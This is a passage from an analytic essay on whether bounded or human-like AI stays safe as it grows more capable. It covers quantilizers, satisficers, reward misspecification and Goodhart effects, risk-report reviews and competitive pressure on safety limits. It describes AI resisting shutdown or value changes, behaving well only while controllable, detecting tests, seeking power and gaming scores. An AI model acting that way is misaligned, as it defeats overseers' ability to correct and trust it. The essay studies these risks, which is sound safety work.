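Cohen and Hutter reply that the component would have no reason to consider this. Every effect it has observed from its choices took place inside a computation that ended when the prediction came out. The simplest theory that fits this experience is that its choices affect only the computation. Adding effects on the outside world would make the theory more complicated without explaining anything more. The component might model the world in detail, since it has to predict people who live there, and still not model its own choices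 as affecting that world.

No human has ever been able to take total control of the world, so the fact that none has done so doesn't show that humans, or an AI that imitates them, wouldn't do it given the chance. Most people probably don't want unlimited power, and an AI that imitated them well would probably share their modest ambitions, but this doesn't hold for people like Stalin.

The claim that very few humans would accept extinction is much easier to defend, because extinction would kill the ruler's own family and friends. But avoiding extinction is a narrow standard of safety. An AI that behaved exactly like a human dictator would meet it, but people would not be safe living under that AI.

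An earlier theorem has the same limitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2022) studied an imitator that can ask a human demonstrator what to do, and needs to ask less and less often. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. This is useful if the demonstrator would almost never do anything terrible, but it offers no protection in a high office that the demonstrator would probably abuse.

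Today's leading language models are not pure imitators anyway. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, they are reward-seeking agents that training ties to a purely predictive model. In a simple version, training maximises

$$E[\text{reward}]-\beta D$$

where $D$ measures how far the agent strays from what the predictive model expects a trusted person to do, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for straying. If the agent always takes an action to which the predictive model gives probability $q$, then $D=\ln(1/q)$.

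Cohen and colleagues show that this tie may not reliably control an advanced agent, because a sensible predictor's forecasts of human behavior are less certain in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the predictor gives some drastic action a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a familiar situation. The agent's penalty for taking that action is then $\beta\times 6.9$. In an unprecedented situation, the predictor might give the same action a probability of 1 in 10, which reduces the penalty to $\beta\times 2.3$. The restraint would be weakest where the agent has no human example to follow, and having great power over people is one of the situations with the fewest examples.

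### Safe without being human-like

An AI may not need human motives. Carlsmith argues that it is most important for the AI to reject "rogue" options, such as seizing power or resisting being switched off, in the situations it actually meets. It could do this reliably for reasons no human shares, just as an image classifier can sort cat pictures well enough for everyday use without processing them the way people do.

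A human-like AI might even be worse in this respect. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist being killed or having their values altered by force, so a faithful copy of a person might resist when its makers tried to shut it down or correct it. That resistance is understandable in a person, but it would be a serious fault in an AI because people need to be able to fix its mistakes.

Carlsmith suggests rules about the agent's own actions rather than long-term outcomes. An agent with such a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means it will tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so it has no reason to gain power to prevent them.

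Byrnes and Carlsmith disagree about what training against lying would produce, and experiments could help settle the question. Byrnes expects an agent that avoids getting caught. Carlsmith thinks training could produce an agent that refuses to lie, and he takes some comfort from how well current models behave in situations somewhat different from their training. But he admits that an agent pursuing a distant goal would have an incentive to find ways around its rules, that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to refuse power seems extremely dangerous. Human-likeness would help make an AI easier to understand, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

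### Copying only the good parts

Mineault and colleagues propose to copy selected human properties and leave out the flaws. Engineers would need to tell the two apart, and a theorem in Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that watching people is not enough to do this.

Take a student leader in the Swiss experiment who gains 50 points by taking 60 from a follower. Here are two explanations:

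- The leader values money above fairness, and chose well.
- The leader values fairness above money, and gave in to temptation.

Both explanations fit the leader's choice. To copy the leader's values without the biases, an engineer would have to build a machine that takes the money if the first explanation is right and refuses it if the second is.

Watching the leader for longer wouldn't help. Let $R$ be what a person values and $p$ the way that person turns values into choices, with all the biases included. Their behaviour in every possible situation is then

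$$\pi=p(R)$$

An observer sees only $\pi$, and many pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same $\pi$, so watching the person for longer can't reveal which pair is correct. For example, the person could be perfectly rational and value doing what they do. They could also be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option by their own standards, and value the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't rule out these silly explanations by preferring the simplest one, because they can be about as simple as any explanation that fits. Once a program can reproduce the person's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to add that the person always does what they value.

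People can distinguish one another's values from their mistakes because they make further assumptions. They may assume that regret signals a mistake, or that advice given calmly reveals more about someone's values than a choice made under temptation. On the second assumption, the students who recommended the default and then took the money valued fairness. But they may just have recommended whatever sounded respectable. What people say is behaviour too, so an observer needs some assumption about how to interpret it.

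The theorem applies only to behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using evidence from inside the brain. If neuroscientists could identify the circuits that set goals and separate them from those that plan and remember, engineers would have a better basis than imitation provides for copying one set without the other. They would still have to choose which circuits to copy, since the brain presumably has circuits for enjoying revenge as well as for enjoying a friend's success.

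Selective copying looks most promising where there is an independent standard of success. Whether a photograph shows a dog doesn't depend on anyone's values, so engineers can check whether a copied visual mechanism makes a classifier harder to fool. They can also check whether a model's estimates still shift towards an irrelevant number.

Even then, removing the bad parts may damage the good ones. Huang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity linked to biases in two language models, Llama and Qwen. Suppressing these patterns cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost almost nothing on 25 tests of other abilities, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points when the researchers suppressed its judgement biases.

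Mineault and colleagues would also like to copy cooperation and the understanding of other minds, but these have no such independent standard. Someone who reads other people well can use this skill to comfort or swindle them, and loyalty to a group supports both teamwork and feuds. Neuroscientists may eventually explain how these abilities work, but engineers would still have to give the machine a reason to use them kindly.

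## Whether limits still protect as ability grows

Even if giving an AI human limits kept people safe at first, those limits would have to keep protecting people as the AI gained experience, hardware and copies of itself. Human history provides little evidence on whether they would, because no person's brain has ever become a thousand times faster.

### Three limits that machines can escape

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to limited time, computation and communication. People have to learn from the experience of one lifetime, which is less than a million hours. Each person has one brain of fixed capacity and cannot copy its contents into someone else's.

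A machine can escape all of these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion words and parts of words. Griffiths calculates that someone talking without a pause at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also increase a computer's computing power by adding processors, which they cannot do for a human brain. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could consider about three moves a second, with the computer Deep Blue, which could consider vastly more.

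Griffiths illustrates the limit on communication with a tiger. When a tiger eats a person, everything that person has learned is lost, whereas a machine that has already sent its data to another copy of itself loses very little. Engineers can also let many copies gather experience at the same time and train a single system on all of it.

Each of these limits makes the others worse, so easing one also eases the rest. If a hundred copies of a program each spend a day on a different part of a problem and then merge what they have learned, every copy ends up with a hundred days' experience. A hundred people could divide the work the same way, but they would have to explain their parts to each other in words and would lose most of the detail.

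Griffiths argues that some familiar human traits are ways of coping with these limits, so a machine without the limits may lack the traits. For example, people break a task into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use around 50 moves and rely on intermediate stages, such as completing one side. A computer with a huge table of stored solutions never needs more than 20 moves, but an onlooker wouldn't recognise any stages in them. Go experts have found some AI moves alien for a similar reason. Human plans are therefore easy to follow partly because people have limited computing power, and an AI's plans could become harder to follow as its computing power grows.

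Some human caution may also come from having little time to think. In the 2019 talk, Griffiths explains that people overestimate extreme dangers such as shark attacks because they have time to imagine only a few outcomes before they act. Someone who imagined five rounds of Russian roulette at the true odds would picture no shot at all about 40% of the time, so it is safer if the worst outcome comes to mind more often than it should. A machine that can imagine a million rounds doesn't need this exaggeration. It would judge the danger more accurately, but that isn't always good for other people, since a thief who overestimates the chance of prison steals less than one who calculates it correctly.

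Of the limits on human cognition, the limit on communication may restrict power the most. Dictators depend on soldiers and clerks, who need instructions and can misunderstand them, refuse to follow them or tell others about them. An AI that could do this work with copies of itself would depend on far fewer people. Escaping the internal limit on communication would therefore also weaken an external limit, the need for other people's cooperation.

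### A limit that can be turned up

Researchers have a standard formula for a bounded chooser. The chooser starts with default behaviour, such as habits, and can depart from it only so far. In the version in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), the agent picks the probabilities $P$ of its actions so as to maximise

$$E_P[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D(P\,\|\,q),\qquad D(P\,\|\,q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{q(a)}$$

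Here $U(a)$ is the score of action $a$, and $q(a)$ is the probability that the agent would take it by default. The divergence $D$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the default. The solution is

$$P(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b q(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

so each action's probability is proportional to its default probability times $e^{\beta U}$. As *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains, an agent with $\beta=0$ has no capacity to process information and always follows its defaults, while an agent with infinite $\beta$ is perfectly rational. (In the training penalty described earlier, a larger $\beta$ meant more restraint. Here it means less.)

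Suppose an AI runs a warehouse, and its objective counts parcels but not injuries. One option is to switch off a safety alarm that keeps stopping the conveyor belt. People rarely do this, so its default probability is 0.001, but it scores 5 points more than the other options, which all score the same.

| $\beta$ | Probability of switching off the alarm | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
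| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 64% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 96% | 4.8 |

The AI has the same objective and defaults in every row. The low $\beta$ protected the workers, and somebody can turn it up. An owner who watched only the parcel count would see the AI keep improving as $\beta$ rose. Testing at a low setting wouldn't help much, because at $\beta=0.5$ a trial of 50 decisions would miss the problem more than half the time.

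More ability can also make an agent safer. If the objective had counted injuries, so that switching off the alarm scored 5 points less than the alternatives, raising $\beta$ to 2 would have cut the probability of switching it off to about 1 in 22 million. In this model, weak optimisation protects people from mistakes in the objective, but it also makes an agent with a good objective more dangerous.

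The reason an agent stops short of the maximum also matters. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes an agent that tries to get the highest score and stops only because it runs out of resources, though to an observer it looks as if it were weighing the score against the effort of thinking. Such an agent has no preference for moderation, so with more resources it would carry on towards the maximum. Similarly, in the anchoring calculation, the bias nearly vanished when thinking took little effort.

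An agent designed to stop even when it has the resources to continue might be more reliable. Researchers have proposed several such designs.

### Agents that settle for good enough

The simplest proposal is a satisficer, which would be content with nine paper clips and leave the rest of the world alone. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this is much less safe than it sounds.

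Armstrong's satisficer is content once the expected number of paper clips reaches its target of nine, for example when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It can reach this target by making the clips itself. If it is able to rewrite its own program, it can also turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser make them. A maximiser does at least as well by the same measure:

$$E[U \mid \text{a maximiser is at work}]\;\ge\;E[U \mid \text{a satisficer is at work}]$$

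If the satisficer could have reached its target, it could also reach it by becoming a maximiser. If making paper clips is complicated and rewriting its own program is easy, the rewrite may be the first acceptable plan it finds. Nothing in its goal counts against this plan. It could also leave its own program alone and build a maximiser as an assistant, which might go on working long after the satisficer's target was met.

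One reader described a case in which a satisficer needs to change itself. A contestant on a game show tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paper clips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 knows that she will accept the 9, so her expected winnings are $(8+9)/2=8.5$, below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect $(8+10)/2=9$. The contestant can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss. Another reader replied that an agent that could commit to a strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9. It wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but only because it would already be acting like a maximiser.

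Other readers objected to Armstrong's definition because an agent that needs only an *expected* nine clips would accept a one in $10^{100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$, which almost certainly produces nothing. They suggested it might be more natural to put the limit into the goal itself, so that a tenth clip is worth nothing and the agent has no reason to become a maximiser of paper clips. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a capped goal. It can always become slightly more certain that it has nine clips, and may use enormous resources to keep recounting them.

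*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If the target is 9 paperclips, too many would be as bad as too few, so an agent that released a maximiser would usually miss it. But an even chance of 0 or 18 paperclips also has an expected value of 9, so the target alone doesn't rule out wild gambles.

Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, but not that every satisficer would become one. That depends on how the agent chooses among plans that are all good enough. A human satisficer usually takes the first acceptable option that comes to mind, which for most people is fairly ordinary. Simon's house seller accepts $16,000 without thinking of forging the deeds to the house next door. Much of the safety therefore comes from which options people tend to think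 of, and giving a machine a threshold doesn't make it tend to think of the same ones.

### Choosing among human-like actions

Quantilizers are meant to supply that tendency. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2015, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), summarises the idea. Engineers start from a distribution of actions, weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random using the human weights. It imitates people when $q$ is 100% and gets closer to a maximiser as $q$ shrinks.

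This design guarantees a limit on expected harm. The top fraction contains only $q$ of the total probability, so selecting from it can multiply any action's probability by at most $1/q$. The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be if people had chosen. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the proof. If 1 human-like action in 10,000 is ruinous, the limits are as follows.

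| Fraction $q$ | Highest possible chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100% (plain imitation) | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

A quantilizer can therefore be much safer than an agent that merely has limited computation. With $q$ at 10%, the warehouse AI would switch off the alarm at most 1% of the time, whether doing so scored 5 points more than the alternatives or 5 million. This limit doesn't depend on how well the machine calculates scores, so in that respect it still holds as the machine becomes more capable. It is probably the best answer to the claim that every limit fails once a system becomes powerful.

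MIRI also considers whether a quantilizer would avoid Armstrong's problem. Handing control to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but people rarely do it, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either. This depends on how often people would do it. If 1 person in 50 would pass a task to a powerful AI, and this gave the best score, a quantilizer with $q$ at 2% would do it every time.

The guarantee also applies to the action as a whole, and can fail if the agent chooses each step separately. If a plan has three steps and a person would take each one time in ten, they would carry out the whole plan only once in 1,000 times. A quantilizer with $q$ at 10% that chose each step separately would carry out the plan every time if those steps scored highest. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

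Carey adds the condition that the score must leave out only costs, not benefits. If these hidden costs average 0.1 points in the human examples, a quantilizer with $q$ at 5% incurs hidden costs of at most 2 points on average. But if the score can also leave out benefits, large hidden benefits may cancel out large hidden costs in the human examples. The quantilizer might then select only the examples with the costs, and there would be no useful guarantee.

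Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks where the score was misleading. In one, a simulated creature was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forwards and fell over. In another, a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than maximisers by the true standard on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only when $q$ was 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, although pinball was the one task to which the guarantee applied.

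For an AI with great power, a quantilizer's biggest weakness is that it starts from human behavior. In the first Swiss experiment, leaders with three followers and four options had a predicted 78% chance of choosing a harmful option. If a quantilizer learned from those leaders, ranked the options by the leader's own pay and kept the top half, it would choose harm every time. A quantilizer is guaranteed to be at most a fixed number of times worse than people, which is reassuring only where people behave well.

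It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer on a large scale. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one reply describes how to train one as an open problem.

### When mistakes in the score can be extreme

Developers already use a limit like the one in the bounded-choice formula when they train language models. They penalize the model for straying from a predictive model, but this penalty can weaken in unfamiliar situations. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a different problem, which arises when the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount.

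Kwa and colleagues distinguish light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are extraordinarily rare, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are less rare. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average. They prove that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the original behaviour, yet are no more useful than the original.

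For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores more than $t$ points by mistake is $1/t^2$. A model could learn to produce such answers slightly more often and behave normally the rest of the time.

| Size of the mistake | Normal chance | New chance | Average points gained | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | At least about 10 | 0.08 |
| Over 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | At least about 10 | 0.01 |
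| Over 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | At least about 10 | 0.00015 |

The model gains at least 10 points in every row, but the divergence shrinks towards zero as the mistakes become more extreme. A penalty on divergence therefore hardly discourages this strategy. With a light tail, such as a chance of $e^{-t}$, the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 10 however large the mistake was.

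Satisficers have a related problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that picks at random from all the actions scoring above a "good enough" threshold. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true quality, then as the threshold rises, more of the actions that pass have large errors, and their true quality falls back to the average for all actions.

These theorems show that such behaviour exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow, which could still turn out well. They also tested two models that score answers and found little sign of the problem. The tails were mostly light, and when they searched for answers with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and gained less than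 0.03 points. They warn that later sources of reward may have heavier tails, and suggest capping the reward to prevent the problem.

### Do abler models make messier mistakes?

A more optimistic possibility is that able systems will be too inconsistent to pursue a bad goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times. They split the errors into bias and variance, as in the restaurant example, so a model that repeats one wrong answer has a high bias and a model that keeps changing its answer has a high variance. Their measure of incoherence is

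$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

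The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point on a curved surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

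Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be a reason to worry less about deliberate takeovers, but it wouldn't make the AI safe or predictable. Industrial accidents can kill people, and an observer can't predict a machine that does something different each time.

Incoherence is also a ratio, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, its incoherence is 25%. A bigger model with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6 has an incoherence of 60%, although both kinds of error are smaller. A more incoherent model may therefore be better at carrying out a long plan. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, though this is often impossible for actions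 that can't be undone.

The most important caveat is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear right answer, so the models' training goals were not meaningfully wrong. They write that if a goal is badly specified, the error in the goal could come to dominate as the other errors shrink. The warehouse AI has a badly specified goal, so their results give little reassurance about it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger models had more consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did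 so in less than 1%.

Larger models also acted on their preferences more often. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and compared the answers with the preferences measured earlier. More than 60% of the time, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest.

Some of these preferences were reassuring, such as larger models' stronger opposition to gaining power by coercion. But larger models were also less willing to have their values changed in future, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. All of these were answers to hypothetical questions, with nothing at stake for the models. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would have appeared indifferent rather than inconsistent.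 A model's choices can therefore be less consistent in use than they appear in this study.

The two studies are compatible, because one measured how reliably models carry out tasks and the other measured the preferences expressed in their answers. A person can want the same promotion for ten years and still do badly in every interview. It would be risky to rely for safety on models pursuing consistent preferences unreliably, since with scale their preferences become more consistent and they make fewer mistakes in total.

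### Low risk because of limited ability

In one real case, limits do seem to be protecting people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals.

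Jurkovic and colleagues considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misaligned goals, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the models' limited ability, since one of its main claims is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated a similar risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible".

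People can rely on a model's limits only if they know where those limits are, and finding them is getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which were no longer hard enough to put an upper bound on what the model could do. The model still made some poor choices, and METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

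That judgement drew on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Limited ability can be good evidence that a particular system is safe at a particular time. This evidence doesn't depend much on the system having a human-like mind, since the models can work with far more text at once than a person can remember and fall short in other ways. It is also temporary, because ability can grow. Parents can be confident that a toddler won't crash the family car because toddlers can't drive, but they need a better reason by the time the child is seventeen.

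### The King Lear problem

A long record of good conduct is usually a better reason to trust an agent than its limited ability. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses Shakespeare's King Lear to explain why such a record may not be enough. Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him, and learns what they think of him only after he has given up his power. Similarly, developers can observe how an AI behaves while they can change it or shut it down, but they need to know how it will behave when they no longer can.

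Suppose one AI would behave well in any situation, and another behaves well only while people can stop it. Both pass every test carried out under human control, so a pass is equally likely from either and the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that they have the second kind should still think so after it passes a million such tests.

Karnofsky separates the King Lear problem from that of an AI that misbehaves during testing and hides it, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his drug use. Better detection would help with hidden misconduct, but in the King Lear case there may be no misconduct to detect yet. The AI needn't be pretending, either. Most of the Swiss students recommended a fair division before the game and may well have meant it, and Yudkowsky's young rebels sincerely believe that they will rule better than the people they replace.

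In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed some diesel engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because they could test cars on real roads and examine the device responsible. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world, and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside these systems.

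Developers can create fake opportunities instead, for example by letting an AI believe that nobody is monitoring it. These tests can reveal an AI that misbehaves when it thinks it won't be caught. They are less useful if the AI can tell it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Another approach is to increase an AI's power gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble, which would probably catch some problems. But in the second Swiss experiment, giving leaders two more followers made only a small difference, while adding a more profitable harmful option made a much larger one. Someone who had watched only the first increase in power would have underestimated the effect of the next. The final step, from an AI that people can stop to one they can't, also adds options that no earlier stage could include.

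### Using limited AI to buy time

Karnofsky still sees some hope in limits. His Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes AI systems that care only about the next few hours, that know nothing about human psychology, or whose goals are easy to satisfy. An AI that cares only about the next few hours has little reason to behave well for years in order to seize power later. These limits can be ones that humans lack. People can plan decades ahead and are good at understanding each other, which is part of what makes a human conspirator dangerous.

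On this view, limited AI only has to stay safe long enough to do useful work, not at every level of ability. That work could include finding ways to make less limited systems safe or repairing security holes that a dangerous AI could exploit. This is much easier to defend than the claim that bounded minds are safe in general, and a quantilizer restricted to well-understood tasks might be a reasonable candidate for such a system.

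The plan also has risks. An AI that can do safety research can probably also do research that makes AI more powerful. Developers may also combine many limited systems into a team, with some analysing a problem slowly, some imitating the results quickly, and others dividing up the work. Karnofsky notes that such a team could be far more powerful than any of its members, and possibly more dangerous. Limiting what each member knows would then offer little protection, because the members could share their knowledge.

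Karnofsky guesses that people will eventually be able to build very powerful AI whose limits make it relatively safe, but that AI without those limits will be even more powerful. In that case, the limits will protect people only as long as developers choose to keep them.

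## Competitive pressure to remove limits

Keeping a limit usually has a downside. An AI that must ask a person before it spends money or changes a database finishes jobs more slowly than one that doesn't. If customers prefer speed, the developer that keeps the limit loses sales, and may drop it even if everyone in the company thinks the limit is a good idea.

### Two developers and one limit

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, share a market worth $100 million a year. Both sell an AI that asks a person before taking any risky action, and each earns $50 million. If only one of them drops this limit, its faster product earns $80 million and the other earns $20 million. Each product without the limit also causes accidents that cost an average of $40 million a year, which the developers share equally because an accident puts customers off both products. The table gives Alder's profit first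 and Birch's second.

| | Birch keeps the limit | Birch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps the limit** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Alder drops it** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If Birch keeps the limit, Alder earns 60 by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If Birch drops it, Alder earns 10 by dropping it too and nothing by keeping it. Alder therefore gains 10 by dropping the limit whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both drop it and earn 10 each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

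In the first table, a developer bears half the cost of the accidents its own product causes. Suppose a liability law makes it bear all of that cost and the other numbers stay the same.

| | Birch keeps the limit | Birch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps the limit** | 50, 50 | 20, 40 |
| **Alder drops it** | 40, 20 | 10, 10 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder now does better by keeping the limit, so both keep it. In general, dropping the limit brings in 30 in extra sales and costs the developer $40s$, where $s$ is the share of its own accident costs that it bears. Dropping the limit is profitable only if $30>40s$, or $s$ is below 75%.

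Customers could produce the same result without a new law. If enough of them paid for reliability that a product without the limit took only 65 of the market instead of 80, removing the limit would add 15 in sales, less than the developer's half of the accident costs, which would still be 20. An enforced rule would also work if the expected fine were more than 10, so a regulator that caught only one offender in five would need a fine of more than 50.

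Alder and Birch also have to deal with each other again next year. Alder could promise to keep the limit only as long as Birch does. Birch would then gain 10 in the year it dropped the limit and lose 40 in every later year. The promise deters Birch only if Alder can tell whether Birch has dropped the limit, and if a year's lead doesn't let Birch win the market for good.

The example is optimistic in one way, because the developers pay for all the accidents. If the public paid instead, Alder and Birch would each still earn 50 after both dropped the limit, and neither would have a financial reason to want a rule.

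A developer that accepts some limits on its own may ask for a law that binds its rivals too. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published an essay with five proposals for AI legislation, along with steps that Anthropic has already taken alone. Companies sometimes keep a limit that their rivals haven't accepted, but this example shows why they would rather not do so for long.

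### The person who slows the machine down

The pressure to remove human approval grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs nine minutes for its part of a job and a person needs one minute to check the result. Dropping the check makes the whole job only 11% faster. If a later AI does its part in 5.4 seconds, dropping the same check makes the job about twelve times faster.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that AIs that only give advice ("tools") will lose out to AIs that act for themselves ("agents"). In high-frequency trading, for example, a firm would be too slow if a person had to approve every trade. Human checks may also become less useful. In chess games where each team combined people and computers, the people at first improved on the computer's choices. As the programs got stronger, opponents increasingly won by exploiting the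 people's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about each question and what experiment to try next. Similarly, a doctor who can order a blood test will usually make a better diagnosis than one who has only the notes. An agent can also choose not to act when acting doesn't help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

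This argument supports some kinds of autonomy much better than others. An AI that decides how long to think has far less autonomy than one that runs a company unsupervised. Trading programs buy and sell without approval for each trade, but firms can tightly restrict which trades they make. Competition might therefore lead companies to stop approving each action but keep strict limits on what the AI may do. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

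Some people who want to make AI safer by learning from the brain share this expectation. In The Transmitter, Mineault calls it laudable to focus on tools, as the physicist Max Tegmark and others have urged, but predicts that the economic incentives for automation will lead companies to keep building agents. A brain-inspired safety mechanism would therefore have to work in an agent, and companies would be more likely to keep it if it also made the product more useful, as resistance to doctored images does and a small working memory does not.

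### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will shape AIs much as natural selection shapes animals. Selection needs variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread. AI products meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones, and imitate the most successful.

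In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell them only to avoid getting caught. An agent that follows the weaker rule has more options, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects this process to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls such agents selfish, referring to their behaviour rather than their conscious intentions.

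Suppose that 1% of agents follow the weaker rule and spread 10% faster per generation than the others. They become the majority after 49 generations. This would take more than a thousand years for humans, but less than a year for software with a new version every week.

The prediction depends on which agents spread faster, and people have a lot of influence over that. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals in *The Selfish Machine?*. Wolves competed for food and mates, but breeders chose which dogs would have puppies, and often chose the friendly ones. AI developers similarly decide which systems to release, and have reason to discard any that seem deceitful or hungry for power. They also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign products from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes that parents pass on.

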